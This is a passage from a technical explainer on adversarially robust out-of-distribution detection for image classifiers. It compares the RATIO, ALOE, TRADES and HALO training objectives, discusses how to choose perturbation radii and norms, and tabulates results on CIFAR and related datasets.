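The RATIO networks are better calibrated on the mix of inliers and outliers they trained on than on inliers alone. Augustin and colleagues also measured calibration error on a test set that was half inliers and half outliers, with a random label for each outlier. The error of RATIO-0.25 fell from 20.0% on inliers alone to 6.6% on the mixture, while that of adversarial training at 0.5 rose from 1.1% to 24.2%, all without temperature correction. A random label is right one time in ten on CIFAR-10, so the best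 confidence for an outlier is 10%, and the adversarially trained network is far more confident than that.

A RATIO network thus needs the correction or not depending on how often it receives outliers. If nearly all images are inliers, its uncorrected confidence will understate how often its labels are correct. Correcting the temperature doesn't change any predicted label, and Augustin and colleagues found that it had little influence on AUROC. But the detection threshold has to change with the temperature, because the correction also raises the network's confidence on outliers.

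The calculation suggests a more direct correction, which is to train with a convenient λ and account for the real ratio of inliers to outliers afterwards. For example, at λ = 1, a confidence of 55% on ten classes means that an inlier and an outlier are equally likely. If inliers are a hundred times as common as outliers, the probability that the image is an inlier rises to 99%. The result is reliable only if the network has learned the ideal predictions and the real outliers resemble the auxiliary ones.

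### Restoring a loss on unperturbed images

Changing λ can't fix every drop in clean accuracy, because both terms of the joint objective apply to perturbed images. Adding a loss on unperturbed inliers, as Augustin and colleagues did on Restricted ImageNet, can help.

The clean loss changes the result where the worst-case loss can't become small, even though the unperturbed image lies inside the ball and its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss. Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a frog so that the network can't distinguish it from a turtle. Minimizing the worst-case loss then favours an uncertain prediction around the attacked image, and the prediction for the original photograph may become uncertain too. The clean loss separately trains the network to label the original correctly.

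The researchers say that such a scheme typically raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. Their adversarially trained network at a radius of 3.5 had 93.5% clean accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a publicly available network trained only on perturbed images. Both had 47.7% robust accuracy. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the clean loss may not account for the whole gain.

The extra term also changes the balance with the outliers, because each batch then has twice as many inliers as outliers. If all images have the same weight, the ratio of outliers to inliers falls from 1 to 0.5, which raises the best confidence at equal density from 0.56 to 0.70 with nine classes.

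### How TRADES separates accuracy from stability

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, builds the distinction between clean and perturbed images into the objective. It splits a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. One part is the clean error, the share of images that it already gets wrong without an attack. The other is the boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to change the label. The training loss has a term for each:

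$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. The second, weighted by β, measures how far an attack can move the prediction.

A two-class example shows what β does. Suppose network A gives the true class of an image a probability of 95% before an attack and 40% after it, while network B gives it 60% both times.

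| Loss | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, β = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 2.14 | 0.51 |

Adversarial training uses only the attacked prediction and always favours network B. TRADES favours A when β is small and B when β is large. With β = 0, TRADES becomes ordinary training. A very large β would favour a network that gives every image the same prediction, which attacks cannot change but which is useless for classification.

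The stability term compares two predictions of the same network, so it doesn't need a label and can apply to outliers as well as inliers.

### HALO's objective

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use this property in HALO ("Helper-based AdversariaL OOD detection"). They follow the reasoning behind TRADES but replace the classifier with a detector that rejects an image when the prediction's entropy exceeds a threshold. For auxiliary outliers, this yields one loss term that makes the prediction uniform and another that keeps the detector's decision stable under attack.

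The training loss uses the same stability term as TRADES instead of directly penalising changes in entropy. This term is stricter than necessary because it also penalises a change from "probably a dog" to "probably a cat" that leaves the entropy unchanged. But if the term is zero, the entropy can't have changed.

The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta_1 \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\|p(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, h(x)\Big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\|U\big) + \beta_2 \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\|p(x'+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

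where $U$ is the uniform distribution, $h$ is the helper loss described below, and η plays the part of λ. It has five terms and four adjustable weights:

| Term | Weight | Default | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inlier loss | 1 | 1 | Low probability of the true class |
| Inlier stability | β₁ | 3 | Changes in the prediction under attack |
| Helper loss | γ | 0.5 | Too much stability beyond the radius |
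| Clean outlier loss | η | 2 | Any prediction that isn't uniform |
| Outlier stability | η × β₂ | 6 | Changes in the prediction under attack |

HALO is closer to ALOE than its formula makes it appear. When the network assigns almost all probability to the true class of an unperturbed inlier, the inlier stability term becomes $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$, which is ALOE's inlier loss. When the network's prediction for an unperturbed outlier is uniform, the outlier stability term becomes ALOE's outlier loss minus the constant $\log K$. When both conditions approximately hold, HALO's two stability terms amount to ALOE's objective with a λ of 2, four times the value that Chen and colleagues used. HALO also adds the clean losses and the helper.

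The clean outlier loss reverses the arguments of the KL divergence used in outlier exposure. As a result, it can't exceed $\log K$, or 2.30 with ten classes, and its gradient is very small when the network is almost certain. If the network gives an outlier a 99.9% probability of being a dog, the derivative with respect to the dog logit is about 0.01, compared with 0.90 for outlier exposure's loss. The loss would therefore barely correct the most serious mistakes. The difference may only be in the notation, though, since Lyons Keenan and colleagues also write outlier exposure's loss in this order.

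### The helper loss

Adversarial training tends to push decision boundaries further from the training images than the chosen radius requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, whose method HAT (helper-based adversarial training) introduced the helper loss in 2022, call this an excessive margin and blame it for some of the lost clean accuracy. The helper loss works as follows:

1. Find the perturbation δ that changes the robust network's prediction most within the radius.
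2. Classify $x+\delta$ with a second network that had ordinary training and has no robustness.
3. Train the robust network to give that label to $x+2\delta$, the image with twice the perturbation.

If the perturbation fools the ordinary network, the label in the third step is wrong for the original image. The robust network then learns to keep its prediction out to the radius but to have changed it by twice that distance, so the boundary should fall between the two distances. If the ordinary network isn't fooled, the label stays the same.

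Lyons Keenan and colleagues expected this to improve detection as well as classification. Earlier work had found that more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at recognising unfamiliar classes. Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate, so a method that recovers some of that accuracy might also recover some detection performance.

The researchers also tried a helper loss for outliers, but it made the results worse. AUROC with both inliers and outliers attacked fell from 60.41% to 51.13%, and robust accuracy fell from 47.55% to 42.84%. They suggest that a wide margin is useful around auxiliary outliers because the outliers at test time come from a different distribution. The helper loss may also have hurt because its target is the ordinary network's prediction for the attacked outlier. That prediction will often be confident, which conflicts with the uniform target.

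### Results against ALOE and other methods

Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained HALO and its competitors under similar conditions. For the main comparison, they used a ResNet-18, 128 inliers and 128 outliers per update, and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, eight times ALOE's original radius. They trained for 50 epochs with ten attack steps and tested with a 40-step attack. For the methods based on softmax output, they used GEN, a generalised form of entropy, as the detection score.

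The table shows AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, averaged over six sets of test outliers. ATD, from the paper *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, trains a separate detector on the features of a robust classifier.

| Method | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
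| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

HALO is the only method in the table whose average stays above chance when both inliers and outliers are attacked. Its lead over ATD would be larger without MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which ATD reaches 95.5% under that attack. On the other five sets, ATD averages 39.6% and HALO 58.8%. More attack steps barely lower HALO's AUROC, which is 61.81% after 40 steps and 61.75% after 120.

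ALOE does worse than TRADES under every attack, even though TRADES doesn't train on outliers. In the original tests at 1/255, adding perturbed outliers to adversarial training had improved AUROC by almost 25 points. The larger radius may be responsible, because it creates more points that an attacker can reach from both inliers and outliers. ALOE also had a different network and different auxiliary outliers here. The paper doesn't report its λ for ALOE, so a poorly chosen weight is another possible cause.

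HALO did best on traffic signs, where the test outliers were textures. When both inliers and outliers were attacked at 8/255, its AUROC was 94.25%, compared with 81.00% for ATD and 53.90% for ALOE.

On CIFAR-100, however, HALO's advantage depends on the attack. Averaged over five sets of outliers, its AUROC without an attack was 77.6%, compared with 66.3% for TRADES and 68.4% for ALOE. When only inliers or only outliers were attacked, HALO still led, but at about 52%, hardly better than chance. When both were attacked, HALO scored 30.3%, below TRADES at 32.4%.

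The number of classes explains only a little of this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50 and 75 classes of CIFAR-100. With 25 classes, the average AUROC under both attacks was 35.9%, still far below the CIFAR-10 result. The smaller subsets had fewer training images, which may have hidden part of the benefit of having fewer classes.

HALO's lead over ATD also shrank when both methods were given 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, a slightly different network and much longer training. ATD's average AUROC under both attacks rose from 48.9% to 59.1%, while HALO's fell from 61.8% to 60.8%. HALO was still 7 points ahead on the five datasets other than MNIST.

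### Which terms make the difference?

An ablation on CIFAR-10 compares HALO with versions that lack some of its terms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the weights so that every network in the table had a robust accuracy of about 47% to 48%. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Training | β | Clean accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, inliers attacked | AUROC, outliers attacked | AUROC, both attacked |
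|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 80.57 | 71.94 | 57.61 | 60.76 | 46.26 |
| HAT | 3 | 83.64 | 76.34 | 58.17 | 62.58 | 43.73 |
| HALO without helper | 6 | 83.40 | 90.21 | 75.73 | 77.88 | 58.83 |
| HALO | 3 | 84.22 | 92.04 | 77.62 | 80.17 | 60.41 |

The two outlier terms bring most of the gain. TRADES and HALO without the helper use the same β and differ only in these terms, which add 18 points without an attack and almost 13 under both attacks. The terms also raise clean accuracy by nearly three points, while robust accuracy stays about the same. This agrees with RATIO's finding that perturbed outliers can help classification.

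Adding the helper improves AUROC by another 1.6 to 2.3 points, but the comparison also halves β. A lower β generally raises AUROC on unattacked images, so it may account for part of the gain. A version with β = 3 and no helper would separate the two effects. The gain under both attacks is also small compared with the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of 1.21 points without the helper.

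The outlier terms had limited benefit in the corresponding ablation on CIFAR-100. Adding them to TRADES raised AUROC on unattacked images from 69.52% to 77.22%, but lowered AUROC under both attacks from 30.04% to 26.71%. The helper version, with a slightly lower β, brought AUROC under both attacks back to 30.05%, nearly the same as TRADES alone.

These experiments don't show whether joint training needs separate terms for clean and perturbed images. HALO without the helper far outperforms ALOE in the same benchmark, but it has both clean losses and a larger outlier weight. Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't test ALOE with a λ of 2, which roughly matches HALO's defaults.

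### What the extra weights can and can't tune

The HALO paper measures the effect of the outlier weight, which the ALOE and RATIO papers do not. On CIFAR-10, Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied one weight at a time, keeping the others at their defaults. Raising the outlier weight η improved AUROC in every attack setting and slightly reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Under the ideal-network calculation, raising η would not improve AUROC, so the weight evidently affects what the network learns about outliers as well as its confidence.

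A low stability weight β gives high clean accuracy and a high AUROC on unattacked images, but a lower AUROC under both attacks. Raising β from 3 to 6 helped when inliers and outliers were both attacked and hurt when only one of them was. This may be because β = 6 leaves a smaller gap between unattacked inliers and outliers, which matters more when one of the two is unattacked. The helper weight γ showed no clear pattern, although γ = 0.5 gave the best robust results.

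Separate stability weights for inliers and outliers let a developer favour resistance to one kind of attack. In a further sweep, the best setting against inlier attacks was β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 2, and the best against outlier attacks was β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 5. The average AUROCs show how little this achieved:

| Setting | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 3, β₂ = 3 (default) | 77.58 | 80.14 |
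| β₁ = 3, β₂ = 2 | 77.99 | 80.42 |
| β₁ = 2, β₂ = 5 | 77.60 | 80.73 |

Each specialised setting gained 0.4 to 0.6 points against the attack it was designed for. The setting for inlier attacks also did slightly better than the default against outlier attacks, which suggests that these differences are partly due to chance. More extreme ratios reduced AUROC under both kinds of attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that an extreme weight disrupts the joint learning of accuracy and robustness.

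The default weights seem to be a reasonable starting point, but they don't transfer perfectly. For CIFAR-100 the researchers lowered γ to 0.2, and for the CIFAR-100 ablation they also lowered β to 2.5. Searching all four weights together would be slow. One HALO run on CIFAR-10 takes an hour and a quarter on an Nvidia H100, so trying five values for each weight, or 625 combinations, would take about a month on one processor, even without repeating runs to average out chance.

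A developer also needs outliers to compare the settings on. The published sweeps used the same six outlier sets as the main results, so the best weights are somewhat adapted to those sets. In use, the outliers are unknown in advance, so a fair search would need outlier images from outside both the auxiliary set and the final test sets.

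## Choosing the norm and the two perturbation radii

A perturbation radius means little without its norm and the image size. RATIO's outlier radius of 1.0 is numerically 255 times ALOE's 1/255, but the perturbations themselves differ much less in size.

### Putting the radii on one scale

For an image with $d$ colour values, the perturbations within an $\ell_\infty$ radius ε form a cube, and those within an $\ell_2$ radius form a ball. The longest perturbations in the cube are at its corners, where every value changes by ε, and they have $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

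For a 32×32 colour image, $\sqrt{d}=\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$, so ALOE's 1/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.22. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 1.0, spread evenly, changes each value by 1/55.4, or about 4.6/255. The table converts the published training radii for images of this size.

| Training attack | Norm | Radius | Greatest $\ell_2$ length | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
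| ALOE, default | $\ell_\infty$ | 1/255 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| RATIO-0.25, inliers | $\ell_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.2/255 |
| RATIO-0.5, inliers | $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ALOE, largest radius tried | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 0.87 | 4/255 |
| RATIO, outliers | $\ell_2$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 |
| HALO | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| Original ACET, noise images | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | 16.6 | 76.5/255 |

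The two norms still allow different attacks. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change a hundred values by 0.1 each, or a single value from its minimum to its maximum, while a small $\ell_\infty$ radius rules out both changes.

An $\ell_\infty$ guarantee implies only a weak $\ell_2$ guarantee. A network that resists every perturbation within an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 also resists every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to 4.6/255, because the $\ell_\infty$ cube of that size fits inside the $\ell_2$ ball. But a network that resists $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to 1/255 is guaranteed to resist $\ell_2$ perturbations only up to a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, because an attacker could use the whole $\ell_2$ radius to change a single value.

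Longer perturbations aren't always more harmful. Augustin and colleagues tested their networks in both norms. On CIFAR-100, RATIO-0.5's robust accuracy was 23.9% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 and 18.5% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which allows perturbations up to 1.7 times as long. On Restricted ImageNet, the corresponding figures for RATIO-3.5 were 15.4% and 17.6%, so the longer perturbations did no more damage there. An $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the change on the parts of the image that affect the network's output most, which may make up for the shorter length.

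The conversion also explains why Augustin and colleagues multiplied their radii by seven for Restricted ImageNet. Its images are seven times as wide and as high as CIFAR's, so they have 49 times as many colour values and $\sqrt{d}$ is seven times as large. An outlier radius of 7.0 thus allows the same average change per value as 1.0 does on CIFAR, while keeping 1.0 would have reduced that change to about 0.7/255. An $\ell_\infty$ radius needs no such adjustment, because enlarging a 32×32 perturbation to 224×224 by repeating its pixels multiplies its $\ell_2$ length by seven but leaves its largest single change the same.

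### When a detector can resist both attacks

The joint objective asks for high confidence everywhere within ε_in of an inlier $x$ and low confidence everywhere within ε_out of an outlier $z$. No network can satisfy both if some point $w$ lies within both distances. If the two radii use the same norm, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x-z\| \;\le\; \|x-w\|+\|w-z\| \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{in}}+\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$$

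for any such point. Conversely, if $x$ and $z$ are no further apart than the sum of the radii, the line between them contains a point that both attacks can reach. Resisting both attacks on every image therefore requires

$$\|x-z\| \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{in}}+\varepsilon_{\text{out}} \qquad \text{for every inlier } x \text{ and outlier } z.$$

The condition changes if the norms differ. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius for inliers and an $\ell_2$ radius for outliers, the inlier attack can reduce the difference in each colour value by up to ε_in, and what remains must be longer than ε_out:

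$$\sqrt{\sum_i \max\big(|x_i-z_i|-\varepsilon_{\text{in}},\,0\big)^2} \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

In a two-dimensional example from an early version of the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues place the inliers in a disk of radius 1 around the origin and the outliers in a second disk of radius 1 centred 3 units away. The detector accepts a point $x$ as an inlier if it lies within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, that is, if $\|x\|\le r$. The printed formula has this inequality reversed.

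An attacker can push an inlier out to a distance of $1+\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ from the origin and pull an outlier in to $2-\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$. The circle has to pass between them:

$$1+\varepsilon_{\text{in}} \;\le\; r \;<\; 2-\varepsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

Such an $r$ exists only if ε_in + ε_out < 1. Chen and colleagues set both radii to 0.1, so $r$ can range from 1.1 up to 1.9. Radii of 0.25 and 0.7 would also work, but only with $r$ between 1.25 and 1.3. With 0.6 for both, no $r$ works, because it would have to be at least 1.6 and below 1.4.

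The example also shows the problem with leaving the training outliers unperturbed. Every $r$ from 1.1 to 2 then gives zero training error, so training could stop at 1.95 even though a smaller circle would be safer. With $r = 1.95$, an attacker with a perturbation radius of 0.1 could get any outlier within 2.05 units of the origin accepted, which is only about 0.5% of outliers if they are spread evenly over their disk.

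Real photographs are usually far enough apart that the perturbation regions around them don't overlap. If two 32×32 images differ by 0.1 per colour value on average, their $\ell_2$ distance is at least 5.5, while RATIO's two radii add up to at most 1.5. For $\ell_\infty$ regions of radius 8/255 to overlap, the images would have to differ by 16/255 or less in all 3,072 values. Overlap therefore matters mainly for near-duplicates and is unlikely to explain much of ALOE's poor performance at 8/255. Even when a good boundary exists, the network may be unable to learn it from a limited number of images.

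### Why the outlier radius can be larger

For a classifier to label inliers correctly under attack, two inliers of different classes must be more than 2ε_in apart, and each must also be more than ε_in + ε_out from any outlier. Outliers can be any distance apart, because they should all get the same uniform prediction.

Suppose the closest inliers of different classes were 1.2 units apart and the closest inlier and outlier were 1.8 units apart. A shared radius would have to stay below 0.6, but with an inlier radius of 0.5, the outlier radius could be almost 1.3.

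Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that perturbing outliers also widens the region of uncertainty around them, which may help the network reject test outliers that differ from the auxiliary ones. A larger outlier radius would presumably widen that region further.

The outlier radius also has a limit, because a large enough perturbation can add real features of a known class, and high confidence in that class may then no longer be a mistake. To find this limit, Augustin and colleagues ran a 500-step attack that raised the confidence in a chosen class, then inspected the resulting images. On CIFAR-10 they saw features such as pointed ears for cats and wheels for cars. For both CIFAR-10 and house numbers, class-specific features already appeared at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0, and the researchers questioned whether training should enforce robustness beyond that.

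RATIO-0.25's confidence tends to rise at about this distance. On one CIFAR-10 outlier, its confidence in "cat" was 13% before the attack, 34% at a radius of 1.0, 69% at 1.5 and 97% at 2.0. On the same image, the network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.5 reached 84% confidence in "truck" at that radius. On an outlier for the house-number classifier, RATIO-0.25's confidence stayed at 10% up to a radius of 1.0 and reached 84% at 2.0.

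This limit can be right even though *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* argues that images look essentially the same at 8/255, which allows an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. The two claims are compatible if they concern different networks, because the appearance of a perturbation depends on the network under attack. Augustin and colleagues found only high-frequency noise when attacking an ordinary network, even at a radius of 3.0. Noise has little effect on a robust network, so the attack has to add meaningful features to raise the confidence.

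However, a person might not call an image a cat just because it has some cat-like features. Augustin and colleagues judged the images by eye and report no test in which other people labelled them. Their radius of 1.0 is a reasonable guide for 32×32 images, but the exact limit probably depends on the image and how close it was to a known class before the perturbation.

### What a larger inlier radius changes

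Comparing RATIO's two versions shows the effect of doubling the inlier radius while keeping the outlier radius the same. Each cell gives two percentages, the first for the smaller inlier radius and the second for the larger.

| Inliers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5 → 91.1 | 70.5 → 73.3 | 84.3 → 83.6 |
| House numbers | 96.8 → 94.3 | 64.8 → 68.4 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
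| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 → 69.2 | 42.4 → 45.6 | 54.5 → 55.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 95.5 → 93.9 | 43.0 → 49.2 | 90.6 → 90.9 |

The larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 to 5.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.8 to 6.2 points. It changes the detection of attacked outliers by at most one point in either direction. The trade-off is worst on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy falls by 5.2 points and robust accuracy rises by 3.2.

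The inlier radius matters much more for detection when training uses no outliers. For ordinary adversarial training, doubling this radius raised AUROC under outlier attacks by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on Restricted ImageNet. It also lowered AUROC on unattacked images by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on house numbers. With RATIO, AUROC on unattacked images changed by at most 0.6 points on any of the four datasets.

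*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) found a similar drawback in eight ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on inliers with different $\ell_2$ radii. Small radii had little effect on the detection of unattacked outliers, but large ones made it much worse. Training on auxiliary outliers thus seems to prevent much of the decline in detection that a larger inlier radius would otherwise cause.

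These results support Augustin and colleagues' preference for RATIO-0.25 on CIFAR-10, but only for attacks on outliers. The researchers didn't measure detection under attacks on inliers, where a larger inlier radius should help most. A system that must avoid false alarms under attack might still need the larger radius.

### What happens when both radii grow

Chen and colleagues increased ALOE's shared radius from 1/255 to 4/255. They trained a new network for each radius and tested it at that radius, attacking both inliers and outliers to measure AUROC. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent. ADV is adversarial training on inliers alone.

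| Radius | ALOE, AUROC under attack | ALOE, clean accuracy | ALOE, robust accuracy | ADV, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 91.26 | 93.89 | 84.02 | 84.81 |
| 2/255 | 83.26 | 92.58 | 75.64 | 77.35 |
| 3/255 | 73.46 | 90.84 | 67.66 | 70.81 |
| 4/255 | 75.52 | 90.90 | 69.63 | 70.33 |

AUROC falls by 8 to 10 points with each of the first two increases, then rises by 2 points at the last one. The rise could easily come from chance variation between training runs, because the last two rows describe different networks and Chen and colleagues trained each only once. A perfect attack on a single network couldn't produce a rise, because every perturbation within 3/255 is also within 4/255.

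The test attack may also be part of the explanation. Networks trained without perturbations can be used to check this, because Chen and colleagues tested the same network at every radius. On traffic signs, the ordinary network's accuracy under an attack on the label was 65.46% at 2/255, 47.91% at 3/255 and 47.20% at 4/255. With outlier exposure, accuracy was 57.76%, 38.48% and 38.20%. Increasing the radius from 3/255 to 4/255 barely reduced accuracy, even though it was still far above zero.

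The attack on detection also used ten steps at every radius, so it may have stalled in the same way. If it did, the AUROC of 75.52% is too high. The cause of the stalling isn't obvious, since ten steps of 1/255 are enough to cross the range of 8/255.

On traffic signs, a larger radius also reveals a cost for classification that is barely visible at 1/255:

| Radius | ADV, robust accuracy | AOE, robust accuracy | ALOE, robust accuracy |
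|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 97.13 | 94.14 | 94.58 |
| 2/255 | 93.01 | 82.87 | 82.76 |
| 3/255 | 88.04 | 68.88 | 63.41 |
| 4/255 | 87.79 | 64.16 | 60.97 |

At 4/255, ALOE's accuracy on attacked traffic signs is 27 percentage points lower than that of adversarial training on inliers alone. AOE, which leaves the outliers unperturbed, does almost as badly, so most of the loss comes from including outliers rather than from perturbing them. On CIFAR-10, ALOE is never more than about 3 points behind. RATIO's finding that outliers improve robust accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every dataset and radius. The traffic-sign results are unlikely to be due to chance, because two methods show the same pattern at three radii. Chen and colleagues don't explain this pattern.

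### Why larger radii need longer attacks

PGD has to travel farther in a larger ball, but a single large step can easily miss the worst perturbation because gradients describe the loss only near the current point. The total length of the steps divided by the radius roughly measures how far an attack can search. A value of 2 is just enough to cross from one side of the ball to the other.

| Training attack | Radius | Steps × step size | Total length ÷ radius |
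|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE, smallest radius | 1/255 | 2 × 1/255 | 2.0 |
| ALOE, largest radius | 4/255 | 5 × 1/255 | 1.3 |
| RATIO-0.5, inliers | 0.5 | 7 × 0.1 | 1.4 |
| RATIO, outliers | 1.0 | 20–40 × 0.1 | 2.0–4.0 |
| RATIO, outliers on Restricted ImageNet | 7.0 | 10 × 1.0 | 1.4 |
| HALO | 8/255 | 10 × 2/255 | 2.5 |

The table does not account for RATIO's momentum, which can move the search further. ALOE's search becomes less thorough as the radius grows, so the networks in Chen and colleagues' comparison were trained with searches that differ in thoroughness as well as radius.

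An attack can use fewer steps if each one is larger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked a trained HALO network with a radius of 8/255, adjusting the step size so that the number of steps times the step size was always 2.5 times the radius. When they attacked both inliers and outliers, AUROC was only 1.3 points higher after five steps than after 120, so even the shortest attack was nearly as effective as the 120-step one.

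Using too few attack steps can matter more during training, because the network keeps adapting to the attack. ACET, for example, gradually lost robustness, although RATIO worked well with only ten attack steps on outliers for Restricted ImageNet. A developer who raises the outlier radius should therefore check during training that a longer attack doesn't find much higher losses.

### Changing the outlier radius alone

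The ALOE, RATIO and HALO papers don't vary the outlier radius while holding the inlier radius fixed. RATIO used an outlier radius of 1.0 in every CIFAR and house-number experiment. It resisted outlier attacks far better on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, so the same radius is unlikely to be the best choice for both datasets.

The closest evidence comes from *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022), which trained ten binary classifiers on CIFAR-10. Each treats one class as inliers and the other nine as outliers, and the predicted class is the one whose classifier gives the highest score. In the basic version, training perturbs only the outliers. A larger training radius made these classifiers more robust to large test perturbations but worse on small ones and on unperturbed images.

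Yin chose an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3. Under attacks of up to 0.5, the combined classifier had lower clean accuracy than a softmax classifier adversarially trained at 0.5, by 2.7 points, but higher robust accuracy (72.27% compared with 70.17%). The best outlier radius for RATIO could well be larger than 0.3, because Yin's outliers are CIFAR-10 images and many auxiliary outliers are less similar to the inliers.

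A radius that is too small can also leave a detector vulnerable to larger attacks. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compared ACET with GOOD, a method that trains on provable limits to the confidence around each outlier. They tested both with larger perturbations than those used in training, up to three times as large on CIFAR-10. ACET was typically better at the smaller radii, but GOOD was often better at the larger ones. This suggests that training on attacked outliers protects well up to the chosen radius and less reliably beyond it, so the radius should be at least as large as the attacks a developer expects.

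The three papers also don't test mixed norms, although the joint objective allows them. An $\ell_\infty$ radius for inliers and an $\ell_2$ radius for outliers might suit a system likely to face faint noise on inliers but more concentrated changes to outliers.

A useful experiment would fix RATIO's inlier radius at 0.25 and train with outlier radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Testing each network at all four radii, with inliers and outliers attacked separately, would show how much protection a larger outlier radius adds and whether it causes more false alarms. It would also show whether RATIO's gain in robust accuracy comes from the outliers themselves or from perturbing them more.

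## Which auxiliary outliers to train on

Joint training trains a network to resist attacks on the auxiliary outliers, but an attacker will usually perturb outliers from a different distribution. How well the protection carries over to those depends on which auxiliary outliers are used in training.

### A bound on the error with new outliers

In an early version of the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about this step. They adapted it from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies classifiers that train on one distribution and work on another. Let $U$ be the distribution of the auxiliary outliers and $Q$ that of the test outliers. For every detector $G$ in a given family $\mathcal{G}$,

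$$R_Q(G)\;\le\;\inf_{G^*\in\mathcal{G}}R_Q(G^*)\;+\;R_U(G)\;+\;\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{G}}(Q,U).$$

Here $R_Q(G)$ is the detector's error under attack on inliers and test outliers. It is the average of the false alarm rate and the missed anomaly rate, and an image counts as an error if any allowed perturbation fools the detector. The three terms on the right are:

- the lowest error that any detector in the family achieves on the test outliers
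- the error of $G$ itself when the auxiliary outliers replace the test outliers, which training tries to reduce
- half the divergence between the two outlier distributions.

The divergence measures how much the gap between two detectors' miss rates changes from the attacked auxiliary outliers to the test outliers, taking the largest change for any pair in the family. Suppose detector A misses 10% of the attacked auxiliary outliers and detector B misses 15%, while on the test outliers A misses 30% and B misses 20%. A goes from 5 points ahead to 10 points behind, a change of 15 points, so the divergence is at least 0.15 and adds at least 7.5 points to the bound. When the divergence is small, the detectors rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of outliers, so a good choice on one is a good choice on the other.

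The proof compares $G$ with the best detector $G^*$. The inliers are the same in both settings, so replacing the auxiliary outliers with the test outliers changes only the outlier half of each detector's error. By the definition of the divergence, this can increase the gap between $G$'s error and $G^*$'s by at most half the divergence.

The theorem is little reassurance in practice, because Chen and colleagues never estimate the divergence for real images. In their example with disks it is zero, since every detector there is a circle centred on the inliers and so ignores direction. A neural network is much more flexible. If one network can accept all test outliers and reject all auxiliary ones, and another can do the reverse, the divergence reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

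Such networks probably exist for most pairs of datasets. For example, house numbers are easy to tell apart from ordinary photographs, so the bound is probably vacuous for that pair. Yet ALOE, trained with photographs as outliers, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 91.74% when both the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 inliers were attacked. The theorem doesn't explain why the protection carried over. The 2022 version of the paper omits the theorem.

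### 80 Million Tiny Images and its replacements

The photographs in that experiment came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is a good stand-in for unknown outliers because it is large and varied. Its images are also already 32 by 32 pixels, like CIFAR's.

The drawback of 80 Million Tiny Images is that many unlabelled dogs and trucks remain after researchers remove the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, which make up only 0.15% of the collection (120,000 images). Perturbing the remaining dogs and trucks worsens the conflict between the two losses, because the outlier attack moves an unlabelled dog to a nearby point where the network's prediction is especially far from uniform, often one where the network assigns a higher probability to the dog class.

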